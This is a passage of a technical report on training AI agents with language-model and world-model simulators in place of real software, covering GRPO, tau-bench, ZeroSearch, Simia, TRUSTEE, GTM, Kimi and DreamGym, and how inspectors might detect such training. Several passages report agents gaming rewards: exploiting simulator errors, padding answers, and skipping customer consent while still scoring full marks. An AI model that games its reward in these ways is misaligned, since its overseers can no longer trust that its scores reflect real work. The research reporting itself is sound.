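# Training AI agents in environments simulated by language models and learned world models

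## How agents are trained, and what a simulated environment replaces

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps. It sends a request to outside software, reads the response, and chooses its next request. For example, a coding agent might run a test and read the error message, or a customer-service agent might look up a booking. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. These attempts usually take place in software that actually runs, such as a copy of a website, a database behind a set of tools, or a code repository inside a container (an isolated package of files and programs).

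Since 2025 researchers have also trained agents without running such software. A language model, called the simulator, reads the agent's request and writes a plausible reply, which the agent treats as if it came from a database. This can be much cheaper than building and running the real software. It also leaves less for an outsider to find, which matters for any rule that would permit some kinds of AI system and forbid others.

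### The training loop

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI. They divide what agents train on into environments and tasks. The environment determines which actions the model can take and what those actions do. A task adds an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat on a rental site, and a grader that checks whether the model succeeded. An observation is what the environment returns after an action, a trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, and the policy is the model being trained.

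The loop takes two lines of notation. Let *h*ₜ, the history, stand for everything the agent has seen and done up to step *t*:

*h*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

The policy π gives a probability to each possible next action, and the environment *E* gives a probability to each possible reply:

*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *h*ₜ),  *o*ₜ₊₁ ~ *E*( · | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The sign "~" means "drawn from". *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a shopping site as its example. The observation is the current page and the instruction, the action is a short text such as a search or a click on the buy button, and the next observation is the page that follows.

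The second formula does not show the state of the real environment, which the agent never sees directly. The state includes things like files, database rows and account balances. An action changes the state, and the observation reports part of it. But the policy learns only from histories, actions, observations and scores. If another source produced the same observations and scores with the same probabilities, training would have the same result even if no state existed. Every simulated environment relies on this, and misleads the agent to the extent that its replies differ from the real ones.

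Earlier reinforcement learning for language models did not need an environment of this kind. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares it with agent training. In the earlier form, which made chatbots more agreeable to their users, an episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score. In agent training, an episode lasts many steps, the model can take actions as well as write text, and the environment responds unpredictably to each action. The model may receive a score at each step, but in a common recipe, described in *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), a checker inspects the final state or the whole trajectory and returns a single number.

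Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used way to turn those numbers into an update. The policy attempts the same task *n* times and earns scores *R*₁ to *R*ₙ. Each attempt's advantage is *A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, with both statistics taken over the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, scoring 1 while the rest score 0, the successes get an advantage of about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. The update makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, and a clipping rule limits how far the policy can move at once. Every step of an attempt shares the same advantage, as *Think Fast and Slow* (2026) notes, so a sensible lookup in a failed attempt gets the same negative advantage as the mistake that followed it.

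GRPO requires an environment that can offer the same task from the same starting point many times. The attempts also have to differ in outcome, because if all succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2 to 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. An environment for serious training therefore needs many copies, a quick reset and a broad supply of tasks at the right difficulty. Barber and Denain put the cost of a website replica at around 20,000 dollars, and one interviewee mentioned about 300,000 dollars for a good replica of a product as complex as the office chat program Slack. Single tasks mostly cost 200 to 2,000 dollars.

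*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) describes a further problem with slow environments. When an action takes hours, such as training another model, the policy may be updated many times before the score arrives, so the score reflects an outdated policy. GRPO corrects for the mismatch by reweighting, but its clipping rule assumes that the old and new policies are still close. When they differ too much, the update either becomes erratic or shrinks to almost nothing. A simulator that returns results in seconds avoids the delay.

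### One airline booking, four arrangements

In *τ-bench*, for example, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a small airline for testing customer-service agents, with 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations, 13 tools and a written rulebook. They meant it as a test, but it has all the parts of a training environment. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) still used it, running agents on its 50 tasks.

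Suppose a customer bought a basic economy ticket this morning to fly from Philadelphia to New York on 16 May, and now wants to fly on the 17th instead. The rulebook forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but allows any customer to cancel within 24 hours of booking. A good agent therefore declines the change, offers to cancel and rebook, and waits for the customer to agree. It then makes two tool calls, one to cancel the old reservation and one to book the new flight. The table shows the first call.

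| What answers the agent | How the cancellation call becomes a reply | Where the work happens | Where the cancellation persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database and tool server | A program finds the record and rewrites it | Ordinary processors | In the database |
| A separate language model | The model generates text from a prompt | AI chips | In the transcript |
| A model trained on recorded interactions | The model generates text from weights fitted to logs | AI chips, after a training run of its own | In the transcript |
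| The agent's own model | The policy's weights generate text under a second prompt | The AI chips that already run the agent | In the transcript |

With a running database and tool server, the agent's model writes each call and a Python function carries it out. The function is deterministic, so the same call on the same database always gives the same reply. At the end, a grader compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced and checks that the agent told the customer what she needed to know. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The comparison is quick and needs no judgement, but it can miss a breach of procedure. An agent that cancels without first getting the customer's consent can still leave the database correct and earn the full reward. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

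The tools also have a deliberate gap, because Yao and colleagues left several of the airline's rules out of the code, including the one on basic economy. If the agent calls the function to change a basic economy flight, the change goes through and the reply looks like success, but the final score is zero. An agent trained here has to learn that the tools will not block every action that breaks a rule.

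Part of this environment is already simulated. In *τ-bench*, a language model plays the customer, working from a hidden instruction about who she is and what she wants, and its wording varies from run to run. The other arrangements keep the simulated customer and also replace the lookup.

**A separate language model.** Here, a second language model replaces the database and acts as the simulator. It receives descriptions of the tools, perhaps a sample record, the exchange so far and the latest call, and it writes a response in the format of a reservation. It generates a likely fare instead of looking up a stored one. If the agent cancels the reservation, the cancellation exists only as a line of text unless the designers add a separate record. The simulator has to take account of that line when the agent looks up the reservation ten steps later. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments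 Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (2026) uses this approach with a simulator of eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and trains the agent on a single reward at the end of each trajectory.

That reward is now harder to compute because there is no final database to inspect. The designers must instead compare the agent's calls with a reference list or have another model judge the transcript. The simulation may also close the deliberate gap in the tools. A general-purpose model with the rulebook in its prompt may well return an error when the agent tries the forbidden change, because a sensible airline system would. The agent would then learn to rely on a safeguard that the real software lacks.

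The simulator can be **a model trained on recorded interactions** between agents or people and the real system. Each record contains the history, the call and the reply, and the model learns to predict the reply from the history and the call. In Yang's general form, a world model has three parts estimated from data. One predicts what the environment does next, one predicts the reward, and one captures which tasks people bring. If the logs include successful changes to basic economy tickets, the model can learn this quirk of the system, which a general model could only guess at.

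The real airline system is still necessary, but earlier and for a limited time. Yang would keep some contact with it throughout, to collect fresh data and check results. Yang adds that there are reasons to keep real interaction rare even where it is fast, because an untrained agent in a live account can move money or do other things that nobody can undo. The weakness is that logs cover only what past users and agents tried, and a policy in training will try other things.

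**The agent's own model.** In the last arrangement, the agent's own model also simulates the environment. The same weights generate the cancellation call and then, under a different prompt, the airline's reply, so no message has to leave the machines that run the agent. The training software must still distinguish actions from observations, because the reward applies to the actions (some designs train the model on both roles). The danger is that the simulated environment will share the agent's mistakes. If the model wrongly treats basic economy tickets as changeable, it is likely to simulate an airline that allows the change.

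From the outside, this arrangement resembles the older single-response training that Zhang and colleagues describe, because a model produces a long text and something scores it. The several steps still occur, but only within that text.

### What does not count as simulation

This report uses "simulated" more narrowly than is usual. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* calls the airline's database simulated, and Barber and Denain use the word for a working copy of a rental website. Both are imitations with invented contents, but they are real sandboxes because code executes and a record changes when the agent clicks or calls a tool.

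It makes no difference whether a language model wrote the code. GPT-4 wrote most of the program that fills the airline's database with customers and flights, but once the authors had corrected and run it, the records were as fixed as any others. Labs and their suppliers now use AI to write whole clones of commercial websites, though one researcher quoted by Barber and Denain says many are too buggy to be useful. These bugs recur consistently, so an engineer can find the line responsible, whereas a simulator's mistake may appear in one rollout but not the next. It makes no difference to an inspector either, because a clone that a model coded in an afternoon still needs processors, storage and a server to answer requests.

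Real and simulated environments can also share the same interface. OpenEnv, an open-source framework from Meta listed in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, connects agents to real systems through two standard commands, one to reset the environment and one to take a step. A language model could respond to the same two commands without any change to the agent's code.

An agent can also consult a world model while it works, which is easy to confuse with training in simulation. Before cancelling the reservation, it might use the model to predict the result, compare that with the alternatives, and then act on the live system. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats looking ahead in this way as one of the main uses of world models, alongside more efficient learning. It can improve the agent's choices, but the policy's weights stay the same and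 the action that follows is real. Training in simulation changes the weights, using actions that have no effect outside the simulation.

Even specialists use the term loosely. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) separates renderers, which output what a viewer would see, from simulators, which output the underlying state, and planners, which output actions. By these definitions, a language model that answers tool calls is closer to a renderer than to a simulator, because it produces the reply the airline's system would show and need not track the state behind it.

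### Where the idea came from

World Labs traces the phrase "world model" to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. In machine learning, Yang points to Dyna, an algorithm Richard Sutton published in 1991, as the classic scheme for using real experience to improve both an agent and its model of the world. Most later work refers back to the demonstration in *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They recorded play in a simple shooting game, trained a neural network to predict how the game would unfold, and then trained a small controller entirely inside the network's predictions. The controller also worked in the actual game. During training, however, it found ways to exploit errors in the predictions, and they had to make the simulated game more random to discourage this.

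Language models made the same approach possible without a learned model of physics. In *ToolAlpaca* (2023), Qiaoyu Tang and colleagues had language models play the user, the assistant and the tool, then used the nearly 4,000 resulting conversations to teach smaller models to use tools. The smaller models learned by imitating finished examples. Reinforcement learning, in which the environment responds to the policy's own mistakes, came into such settings later. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) built an emulated sandbox, ToolEmu, to find out how agents might do harm with tools such as bank accounts before anyone built those tools for a test. Yao and colleagues place it among the benchmarks for tool use, which is fair because it was not used for training. But a model that can simulate a bank during a test can also do so during training.

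### Why inspectors care about environments

Some proposals for governing AI sort systems by kind as well as by size, so they need a way to tell one kind of training from another. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes allowing what he calls Tool AI, including capable general models that only answer questions, and forbidding systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Training a question-answering model on agent tasks is one way to add the autonomy. Aguirre would verify compliance mainly through computing power, which *Keep The Future Human* presents as far easier to control than software, but a limit on computation restricts the amount of training without restricting what it teaches. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also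 concentrates on pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, and warns that agreements may later have to cover post-training, where agents usually learn to act. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that verifying most rules requires identifying which models, data and code a developer used. Environments could provide some of that evidence. Pre-training on text doesn't require a fleet of running sandboxes with tool servers and a steady exchange of calls and replies, so an inspector who found one would have a reason to ask what it was for. Finding none would prove much less, because some environments already run without containers, as Barber and Denain point out, and when the policy's own weights generate the observations, the only equipment needed is a model that generates text and a grader that scores it.

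## ZeroSearch and Simia: a general language model answers the agent's tool calls

Web search was a natural first tool to replace with a language model. A search engine takes a short text and returns a few more, it doesn't need to remember earlier queries, and a model trained on much of the web can write a passable result for most questions. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) trained agents on results written by a language model, then tested them with Google. They avoided a real search engine during training because a run can send hundreds of thousands of paid queries and because they could not control the quality of the results.

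### ZeroSearch: search results of adjustable quality

The agent in these experiments receives a factual question. It reasons in writing, sends a query when it lacks a fact, reads five short documents, and either searches again or answers. In ZeroSearch, a second language model writes those documents, while Search-R1, an earlier system used for comparison, gets them from a real search engine.

A general model told to act as Google produces text that does not read much like search results, so Sun and colleagues started from real ones. They had a language model answer questions with a real search engine and kept the queries and documents. A model then labelled each document useful if it contained enough to answer its query, and noisy if it did not. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) three of Alibaba's open Qwen models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on these examples. Changing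 one word in the prompt switches the resulting simulators between useful and noisy results.

The prompt also includes the question the agent is working on and the correct answer, so even a small model that can't recall an obscure fact can write a useful document about it. The method therefore needs questions with known answers, and it risks revealing those answers too early. For example, to find out where the singer Clara Novello's father was born, an agent should need one search for his name and another for his birthplace. A simulator with "London, England" in its prompt could give the answer away in the first reply. The test scores show no sign that this did much harm, since the agents trained in simulation mostly did as well or better on questions that need several steps.

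Other facts in the simulated documents can be wrong. Asked who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, the 14-billion-parameter simulator produced a result that correctly put Tom Dumoulin second but put Geraint Thomas, the winner, third. ZeroSearch reduces the effect of such errors by leaving the documents out of the training update. The update changes the probability of only the agent's own words, so the agent practises searching and reading without being trained to reproduce the invented text. When Sun and colleagues included the documents in one agent's updates, its average test score fell from 36.07 to 34.53.

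Control over quality allows the training to start easy and become harder. At step *i* of *m*, the probability that the simulator receives the word "noisy" is:

*p*ᵢ = *p*ₛ + [(*b*^(*i*/*m*) − 1) / (*b* − 1)] × (*p*ₑ − *p*ₛ)

Here *p*ₛ and *p*ₑ are the starting and final probabilities and *b* is 4. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen agents, the probability rises from 0 to 0.75. Halfway through training, the fraction in square brackets is (2 − 1)/3, so a quarter of the searches return noisy documents. Three quarters of the way through, about 46 percent do. Most of the increase comes in the second half of training. For the smaller Qwen agents, the final probability is 0.25.

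The reward is twice the number of words the agent's answer shares with the correct one, divided by the total number of words in both. If the correct answer is "Tom Dumoulin", a reply of just the name scores 1, while a ten-word reply that includes it scores 4/12, or about 0.33. Sun and colleagues chose this formula after a simpler reward for matching the answer led agents to write very long replies, which were more likely to contain it.

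They then tested every agent with live Google results on seven question sets. The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers. "Base" models have had only the first stage of training, while "instruct" models have also been trained to follow instructions.

| Agent's starting model | Trained with Google | Trained with ZeroSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B base | 39.51 | 40.93 |
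| Qwen-2.5-7B instruct | 38.17 | 39.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B base | 32.81 | 34.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B instruct | 28.13 | 31.70 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B base | 34.21 | 36.07 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B instruct | 30.48 | 30.98 |

Simulated training scored higher in all six rows, though mostly by less than two points, and the order varies between question sets. More strikingly, the simulator's quality mattered little. The Qwen-2.5-3B base model scored 8.82 before any training. Training it against an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, with a prompt and no fine-tuning, raised this to 29.44, about 86 percent of the improvement from training with Google. The agent must have learned largely the routine of searching, such as when to send a query and how to use the results, and roughly plausible documents are enough for that. Closing the remaining gap required a better simulator. Agents trained against fine-tuned simulators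 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 30.47, 33.53 and 34.47, compared with 32.81 for the agent trained with Google.

Sun and colleagues attribute the advantage over real search to the gradual increase in noise. When they fixed the probability of noise at 0.5 throughout, the same agent scored 32.59, almost the same as with Google. But the agent's normal schedule never went above 0.25, so the fixed setting added much more noise as well as removing the gradual increase, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

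The savings are easier to establish. A run of 200 steps, with 64 questions per step and five attempts at each question, sends about 64,000 queries over some 12 hours. Sun and colleagues estimate that these queries would cost $586.70 through a commercial service that supplies Google results. Renting the chips for the simulator costs $17.70 for the smallest version and $70.80 for the largest. The simulator is idle while the training software updates the agent, so several runs could share it, which would reduce the cost further.

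### Simia: an airline and an office simulated from a prompt

Search results rarely have to agree with one another, but booking systems and office software have state, which makes them harder to simulate. If the agent moves a meeting, the meeting should still be in its new slot when the agent looks again. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon tried to simulate such systems. They gave OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini a long prompt and let it work out each reply, rather than training a simulator.

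Simia has two stages. Simia-SFT (supervised fine-tuning) creates finished examples for the agent to imitate. Simia-RL then lets the agent act in a simulated environment and learn from its own successes and failures.

The first stage starts from a small set of recorded trajectories, the seeds. A language model checks that each seed completes its task, contains consistent reasoning and follows the right format, and the pipeline discards those that fail. GPT-5 or o4-mini then receives a prompt containing one seed, the tool specifications, the rules and the output format, with an instruction to write a new task that needs similar problem-solving. The model writes the whole trajectory in a single response, including the user's requests, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and the tools' replies. A program repairs broken formatting and throws out trajectories that call tools which don't exist.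 These final checks cover only structure, so a trajectory in which an airline refunds the wrong amount would pass.

Li and colleagues used this method to expand about 5,000 recorded airline and shop conversations into 90,000 trajectories, and 668 recordings of work in an operating system, an online shop and a web browser into 15,000. For office work, they had only 76 seeds, each a task within a single application. They expanded these into 30,000 trajectories, nearly 400 per seed, and most of the trajectories combine several applications. The seeds came from real environments, so Simia still depends on the engineering that went into building them.

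In the second stage, o4-mini replies to the agent one step at a time. For the airline and the shop, its prompt contains:

- the company's rules and the specifications of the tools;
- a reference trajectory, which is a recorded conversation about a similar case;
- everything that has happened so far in this attempt;
- the agent's latest message.

Under the instructions, the simulator first checks the format of a tool call and returns an error if the format is wrong. Otherwise, it uses a related result from the reference trajectory if there is one, and generates a reasonable result if not. When the agent writes to the customer instead of calling a tool, the simulator writes the customer's next message. It outputs a marker when the conversation should end.

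The reference trajectory thus serves as a small, incomplete database. In one example, the agent looks up a customer named Nina Cho, a lookup that the reference doesn't contain. The simulator takes her reservation number from the earlier conversation, because a profile should list it, and makes up an email address, a date of birth and a credit card. The made-up details cause no problems as long as they stay the same for the rest of the attempt.

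The simulator for office work received more information. Its prompt lists the current application, the valid actions, the task and the history, and has a field for the task's testbed data, which is the material the real benchmark uses to set up the task. This is in tension with the paper's abstract, which presents simulation as possible without such data. It also affects how to interpret the results, because Li and colleagues used office work to compare training in simulation with training in the real environment.

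At the end of an attempt, o4-mini also sets the reward. It receives the full history in a second prompt and judges whether the agent completed the task, and its answer becomes a 1 or a 0. The office version of the prompt includes a warning not to accept the agent's claim to have finished. The airline version requires a 0 if the agent broke the rules, even if the customer got what she wanted. This is stricter than the database check in *τ-bench*, which can miss a breach of procedure. However, o4-mini has only a transcript that it helped to write. If it wrongly reported earlier that a booking had gone through, it will probably count that booking as made.

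### What Simia's agents could do afterwards

Li and colleagues tested the customer-service agents on the airline and shop tasks in *τ²-Bench*, a corrected successor to *τ-bench* whose tools also actually run. For office work they used OfficeBench, where tasks involve programs such as Word, Excel, a calendar and email. The table shows three agents' scores at each stage, averaged over two groups of tasks.

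| Agent and benchmark | Before training | Imitating the seeds | Imitating the expanded set | After simulated reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, *τ²-Bench* | 14.7 | 30.4 | 40.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, *τ²-Bench* | 23.8 | 35.7 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OfficeBench | 19.2 | 25.9 | 42.6 | 49.6 |

On *τ²-Bench*, nearly all the improvement came from imitation, and reinforcement learning added less than three points. The best result came from imitation alone, which raised Qwen2.5-32B from 36.9 to 58.9, with most of the gain on airline tasks, where its score rose from 25.0 to 56.0. The trained model beat GPT-4o (54.2) but scored below o4-mini (63.2) and GPT-5 (67.6), the two models that wrote its training data. At least part of the improvement must come from distillation, in which a weaker model learns to copy a stronger one, so a score below the teachers' is expected.

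Li and colleagues also compared simulated trajectories with an equal number of recorded ones. Agents that imitated the simulated trajectories did about as well on OfficeBench and on AgentBench, a collection of computer and web tasks, and somewhat better on *τ²-Bench*. The larger gains came from using more simulated trajectories, since another 10,000 are easy to produce. But on AgentBench, the expanded set raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 40.6 to 42.6.

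The choice of simulator mattered most for customer service. In a smaller trial with 15,000 trajectories, an agent trained on data from GPT-5 scored 40.2 on the shop's tasks, while one trained on data from o4-mini scored 28.7. Their scores were close on most of the other tests. This could be because customer service depends on following long written rules, which a weaker simulator may apply inconsistently, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

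The agents are also weak on consistency. Qwen2.5-32B, trained on simulated data, completed 61.7 percent of the shop's tasks on a single attempt but only 38.6 percent when it had to succeed on all three attempts. A 70-billion-parameter model from the group that produced the seed conversations dropped less, from 63.2 to 46.5 percent. On airline tasks, Qwen2.5-32B was the more consistent of the two.

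### The direct comparison with a real environment

These results don't show whether reinforcement learning works as well in a simulated environment as in a real one. To test this, Li and colleagues took the Qwen2.5-7B agent already trained to imitate the office examples and trained it further with reinforcement learning, once with o4-mini answering its tool calls and once with OfficeBench's own software. They trained on tasks with one application and tested on tasks with two or three.

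| | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| After training in the real environment | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| After training in the simulated environment | 64.7 | 34.5 |

The agent trained in the simulated environment scored higher than the one trained in the real environment, but the test was small, so the safer conclusion is that the simulated environment was not noticeably worse for training. Li and colleagues do not state how many tasks the test had, but their percentages fit 51 tasks with two applications and 55 with three. If those counts are right, the agent trained in simulation completed 33 and 19, and the other completed 31 and about 16 (28.6 percent is not a whole number of tasks out of 55, so it may be an average over several runs). The difference is about five tasks out of 106. If the two agents were equally good and the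 tasks were independent draws, a gap at least that large would appear by chance nearly half the time. The agent trained in simulation stayed ahead on the three-application tasks throughout training, but successive scores from the same run tend to move together, so they add little independent evidence.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to error messages. When an action fails, OfficeBench returns a short fixed message. In the case they describe, o4-mini instead returned a specific explanation, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent then changed its plan and earned the reward.

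This could help because an agent that reads "failed" without finding out why may fail all 16 of its attempts, and under group relative policy optimization it then learns nothing from the task. An explanation can help one attempt succeed, and the update can then reinforce that attempt.

The explanation also departs from how the real software behaves. An agent that is always told why an action failed gets less practice at finding the reason itself, for instance by checking the calendar for a conflict. This did no visible harm on OfficeBench, where the agent did at least as well when the short messages returned. It could matter more where an agent has to diagnose unexplained faults, which is a large part of system administration. The explanation may also be false. o4-mini may have taken the lunch break from the testbed data, revealing a fact that the real program withheld, or it may have invented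 the break because people usually eat at noon, in which case the agent learned to respect a rule that does not exist.

Even if better messages explain the result, that is only a weak argument for simulation, because an engineer could add the same explanations to the real software. Training in that improved environment, or in a simulated one restricted to short messages, would show whether the wording or the simulation was responsible. Li and colleagues ran neither experiment. They also did not test the o4-mini judge separately from o4-mini's replies, so a more lenient or more informative reward could also have helped.

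### TRUSTEE: one small model in every role

Simia relies on recorded tasks and a proprietary model. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUSTEE, a system that uses neither. The open model Qwen3-8B writes the tasks, plays the user, answers the tool calls and judges the result. The only outside material is a collection of tool descriptions from a public marketplace, which contain names and parameters but no working code.

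For each task, TRUSTEE selects one to ten tools. The model then invents a user with a level of expertise, a goal and an opening request, and lists the tools a good agent should call. The agent sees only the request and the tool descriptions. At the end, the judge scores the attempt 1 if it meets every criterion, 0 if it meets most of them and −1 if it fails badly.

Tang and colleagues give the tasks a difficulty level from 1 to 100. The level rises by three when the average reward in a batch is above 0.5 and falls by three when it is below zero. Higher levels bring more tools, longer conversations, vaguer users, shorter instructions for the agent and a stricter judge. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls, Qwen3-8B rose from 39.88 to 46.38 with this adjustment, but only to 41.50 when every task had the maximum difficulty.

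That agent trained entirely against a copy of its own starting model, so it cannot have improved just by learning from a stronger one. Tang and colleagues argue that it improved because the simulating model has more information than the agent. The simulator's prompt contains the user's goal and the expected tool calls, which the agent must work out, and judging an attempt against a known solution is easier than producing a solution. Their experiments partly support this. Hiding the goal from the simulator cut the multi-turn score from 46.38 to 43.00, and hiding the expected calls cut it to 44.38. The agent still improved without either, so the simulator's extra information cannot fully explain the improvement.

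The gains on *τ²-Bench* were small. Qwen3-8B went from 24 to 26 percent on the airline tasks, a difference of one task if the set still has 50, and from 42.98 to 45.61 percent on the retail tasks. TRUSTEE improved a base model far more on simple tool calls, from 8.38 to 83.92 percent on one part of the Berkeley test, but that model could barely produce a usable call before training. After the same training, it still completed only 5.26 percent of the retail tasks. In simulation, an agent seems to learn the format of a tool call much more easily than it learns to handle a complicated case. When Tang and colleagues applied Simia-RL to the same model, it did much worse than TRUSTEE on most of these tests.

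Tang and colleagues also tested the judge, which many simulated systems use without checking. On 410 attempts with mostly known outcomes, its verdict was right 87 percent of the time. It approved 93 percent of the correct attempts, but 28 percent of those it approved were wrong according to a fixed scoring program. That program also made mistakes. When the researchers examined 20 attempts by Qwen3-8B that it had marked as wrong, ten were correct, and the program had rejected them mostly because it required an exact match. A reward this noisy can evidently still train an agent, although an agent that trained for longer would have more opportunity to learn which mistakes the judge overlooks.

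Tang and colleagues do not think the replies need to be accurate. If an agent asks for the weather in Seattle, they argue, the actual temperature matters less than whether the agent chose the right tool, passed the right city and date, and read the answer properly. This is convincing for a weather report, because the agent's next step doesn't depend on whether it is really raining, but less convincing for software in which the agent needs to learn what its actions cause, such as the airline whose tools let forbidden changes through. Tang and colleagues do acknowledge that the simulating model may not produce sufficiently complex tasks or accurate rewards when there are many tools and turns.

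### GTM: a smaller model for 20,000 tools

A model built only for simulation can be smaller still. In *GTM*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate more than 20,000 tools in 300 fields, from finance to robotics. Few of these tools were run to produce the training data. A language model invented many of the tool specifications, and the rest came from two existing collections. A language model also wrote the example calls and replies and checked them for contradictions. The training set includes deliberately faulty calls, such as ones with a missing parameter or a value of the wrong type, each paired with a suitable error message.

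GTM therefore learned what a tool's reply should look like, and Ren and colleagues tested it on that. A larger model judged whether the replies had the right format, made sense and agreed with earlier turns. GTM passed 89.4 percent of these checks on average, compared with 85.8 percent for a general Qwen model nine times its size. Neither figure measures how often a reply matched what a working tool would return.

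Three training experiments come closer to answering that. In the first, GTM replaced a web search service. The agent's score rose from 0.328 to 0.418, against 0.424 with the real service, and each training step took 105 seconds instead of 661. Most of the speed-up probably came from avoiding the service's limit of 40 requests a minute, because simulated searches were only about twice as fast as real ones (0.48 seconds on average, against 0.92). As in ZeroSearch, the simulator received the correct answers during training.

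The second experiment used a document retrieval tool, after Ren and colleagues had removed everything similar from GTM's training data. With the real tool, the agent improved from 0.21 to 0.40 over 100 steps. With GTM, it reached 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed, which they attributed to accumulating errors. If training had stopped at step 40, it would have looked successful. A third agent trained for 30 steps with GTM and 70 with the real tool, and finished at 0.41. This suggests a modest role for simulators as a warm-up before real training, although here the warm-up saved only about 15 percent of the time.

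In the last experiment, the agent rewrote programs for Nvidia chips, and GTM replaced the tool that compiled, ran and timed them. Ren and colleagues first fine-tuned GTM on recorded results of this kind until it could predict from the text alone, with 91 percent accuracy, whether a program would compile. Training the agent with GTM took about 5,500 seconds, compared with 61,000 with the real tool. Before training, none of the agent's programs were both correct and at least as fast as the standard version. After training with GTM, 5 percent were, compared with 8 percent after training with the real tool.

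Ren and colleagues also compared their invented tools with 39,000 real ones listed on a marketplace for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside software. The two sets overlapped by a little over 20 percent. Many of the real tools missing from GTM's training connect to particular services, such as Slack or GitHub, or manage servers. These are hard to simulate because their replies depend on what is stored in someone's account or on their machine.

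### Simulated tools and real sandboxes at Moonshot AI

All of these agents are small, and research groups trained them to demonstrate a method. A larger developer can use simulation where it works and pay for real environments elsewhere, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did in 2025 for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. The company's paper, *Kimi K2*, describes agents that work with simulated environments and simulated users on tasks with written criteria. A language model then judges the results and filters them for training.

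Moonshot gathered more than 3,000 real tool specifications and had language models create over 20,000 more. Its simulator stored the state and updated it after each call, which addresses the weakness of systems that record a cancelled booking only in the transcript. It also deliberately produced occasional partial failures. The judge kept only the successful trajectories, and K2 learned by imitating them. As in Simia-SFT, the simulated tools supplied finished examples instead of replying to K2 during reinforcement learning.

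For programming, Moonshot ran code in real sandboxes, where a test either passes or fails, and acknowledged that simulated replies have limited fidelity. Its system could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. Using real sandboxes for code makes sense given the results above, because a language model can write a believable reply from a calendar or a shop, but a single wrong character in a program can change its output.

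The successor appears to have moved further towards real environments, at least in reinforcement learning. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and reinforcement learning on tasks up to a million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), with "persistent rollout and sandbox states". This suggests Moonshot can save a half-finished attempt together with the machine it was using and continue later. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, in the engineering newsletter codepointer, reports 51 million sandboxes, each a small virtual machine. Moonshot released AgentENV, the software that runs them, in July 2026 (Open Source For You, *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The abstract does not mention simulated tools, though Moonshot may still use them to write examples for the model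 to imitate.

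## DreamGym: a small model trained to imitate the environment

Simia used a large proprietary model to guess how an airline or an office program would reply. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead trained a much smaller model on recordings of the environment it would replace. Their system, DreamGym, came from Meta and three American universities, and they published a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The simulator has eight billion parameters and responds to the agent at every step of reinforcement learning. The experiments compare simulated and real reinforcement learning across three agents, three benchmarks and two algorithms, whereas Simia's comparison covered one agent on one benchmark. DreamGym's results vary enough to show where a simulator falls short.

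### A simulator that reasons before it replies

The simulator, which Chen and colleagues call the experience model, represents a web page without its HTML, as a list of the elements an agent might use, such as a link to the next page of orders. Each element has a number, a type and a description. When the agent visits a real site, a conversion step reduces each page to the same format. For one of the benchmarks, a language model is prompted in this step to pick the 3 to 10 most relevant elements and add a sentence on what should happen next, and the agent receives both. This makes simulated and real pages more alike, but a score on the real site then partly reflects the language model's help.

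The experience model predicts the next page and the reward together:

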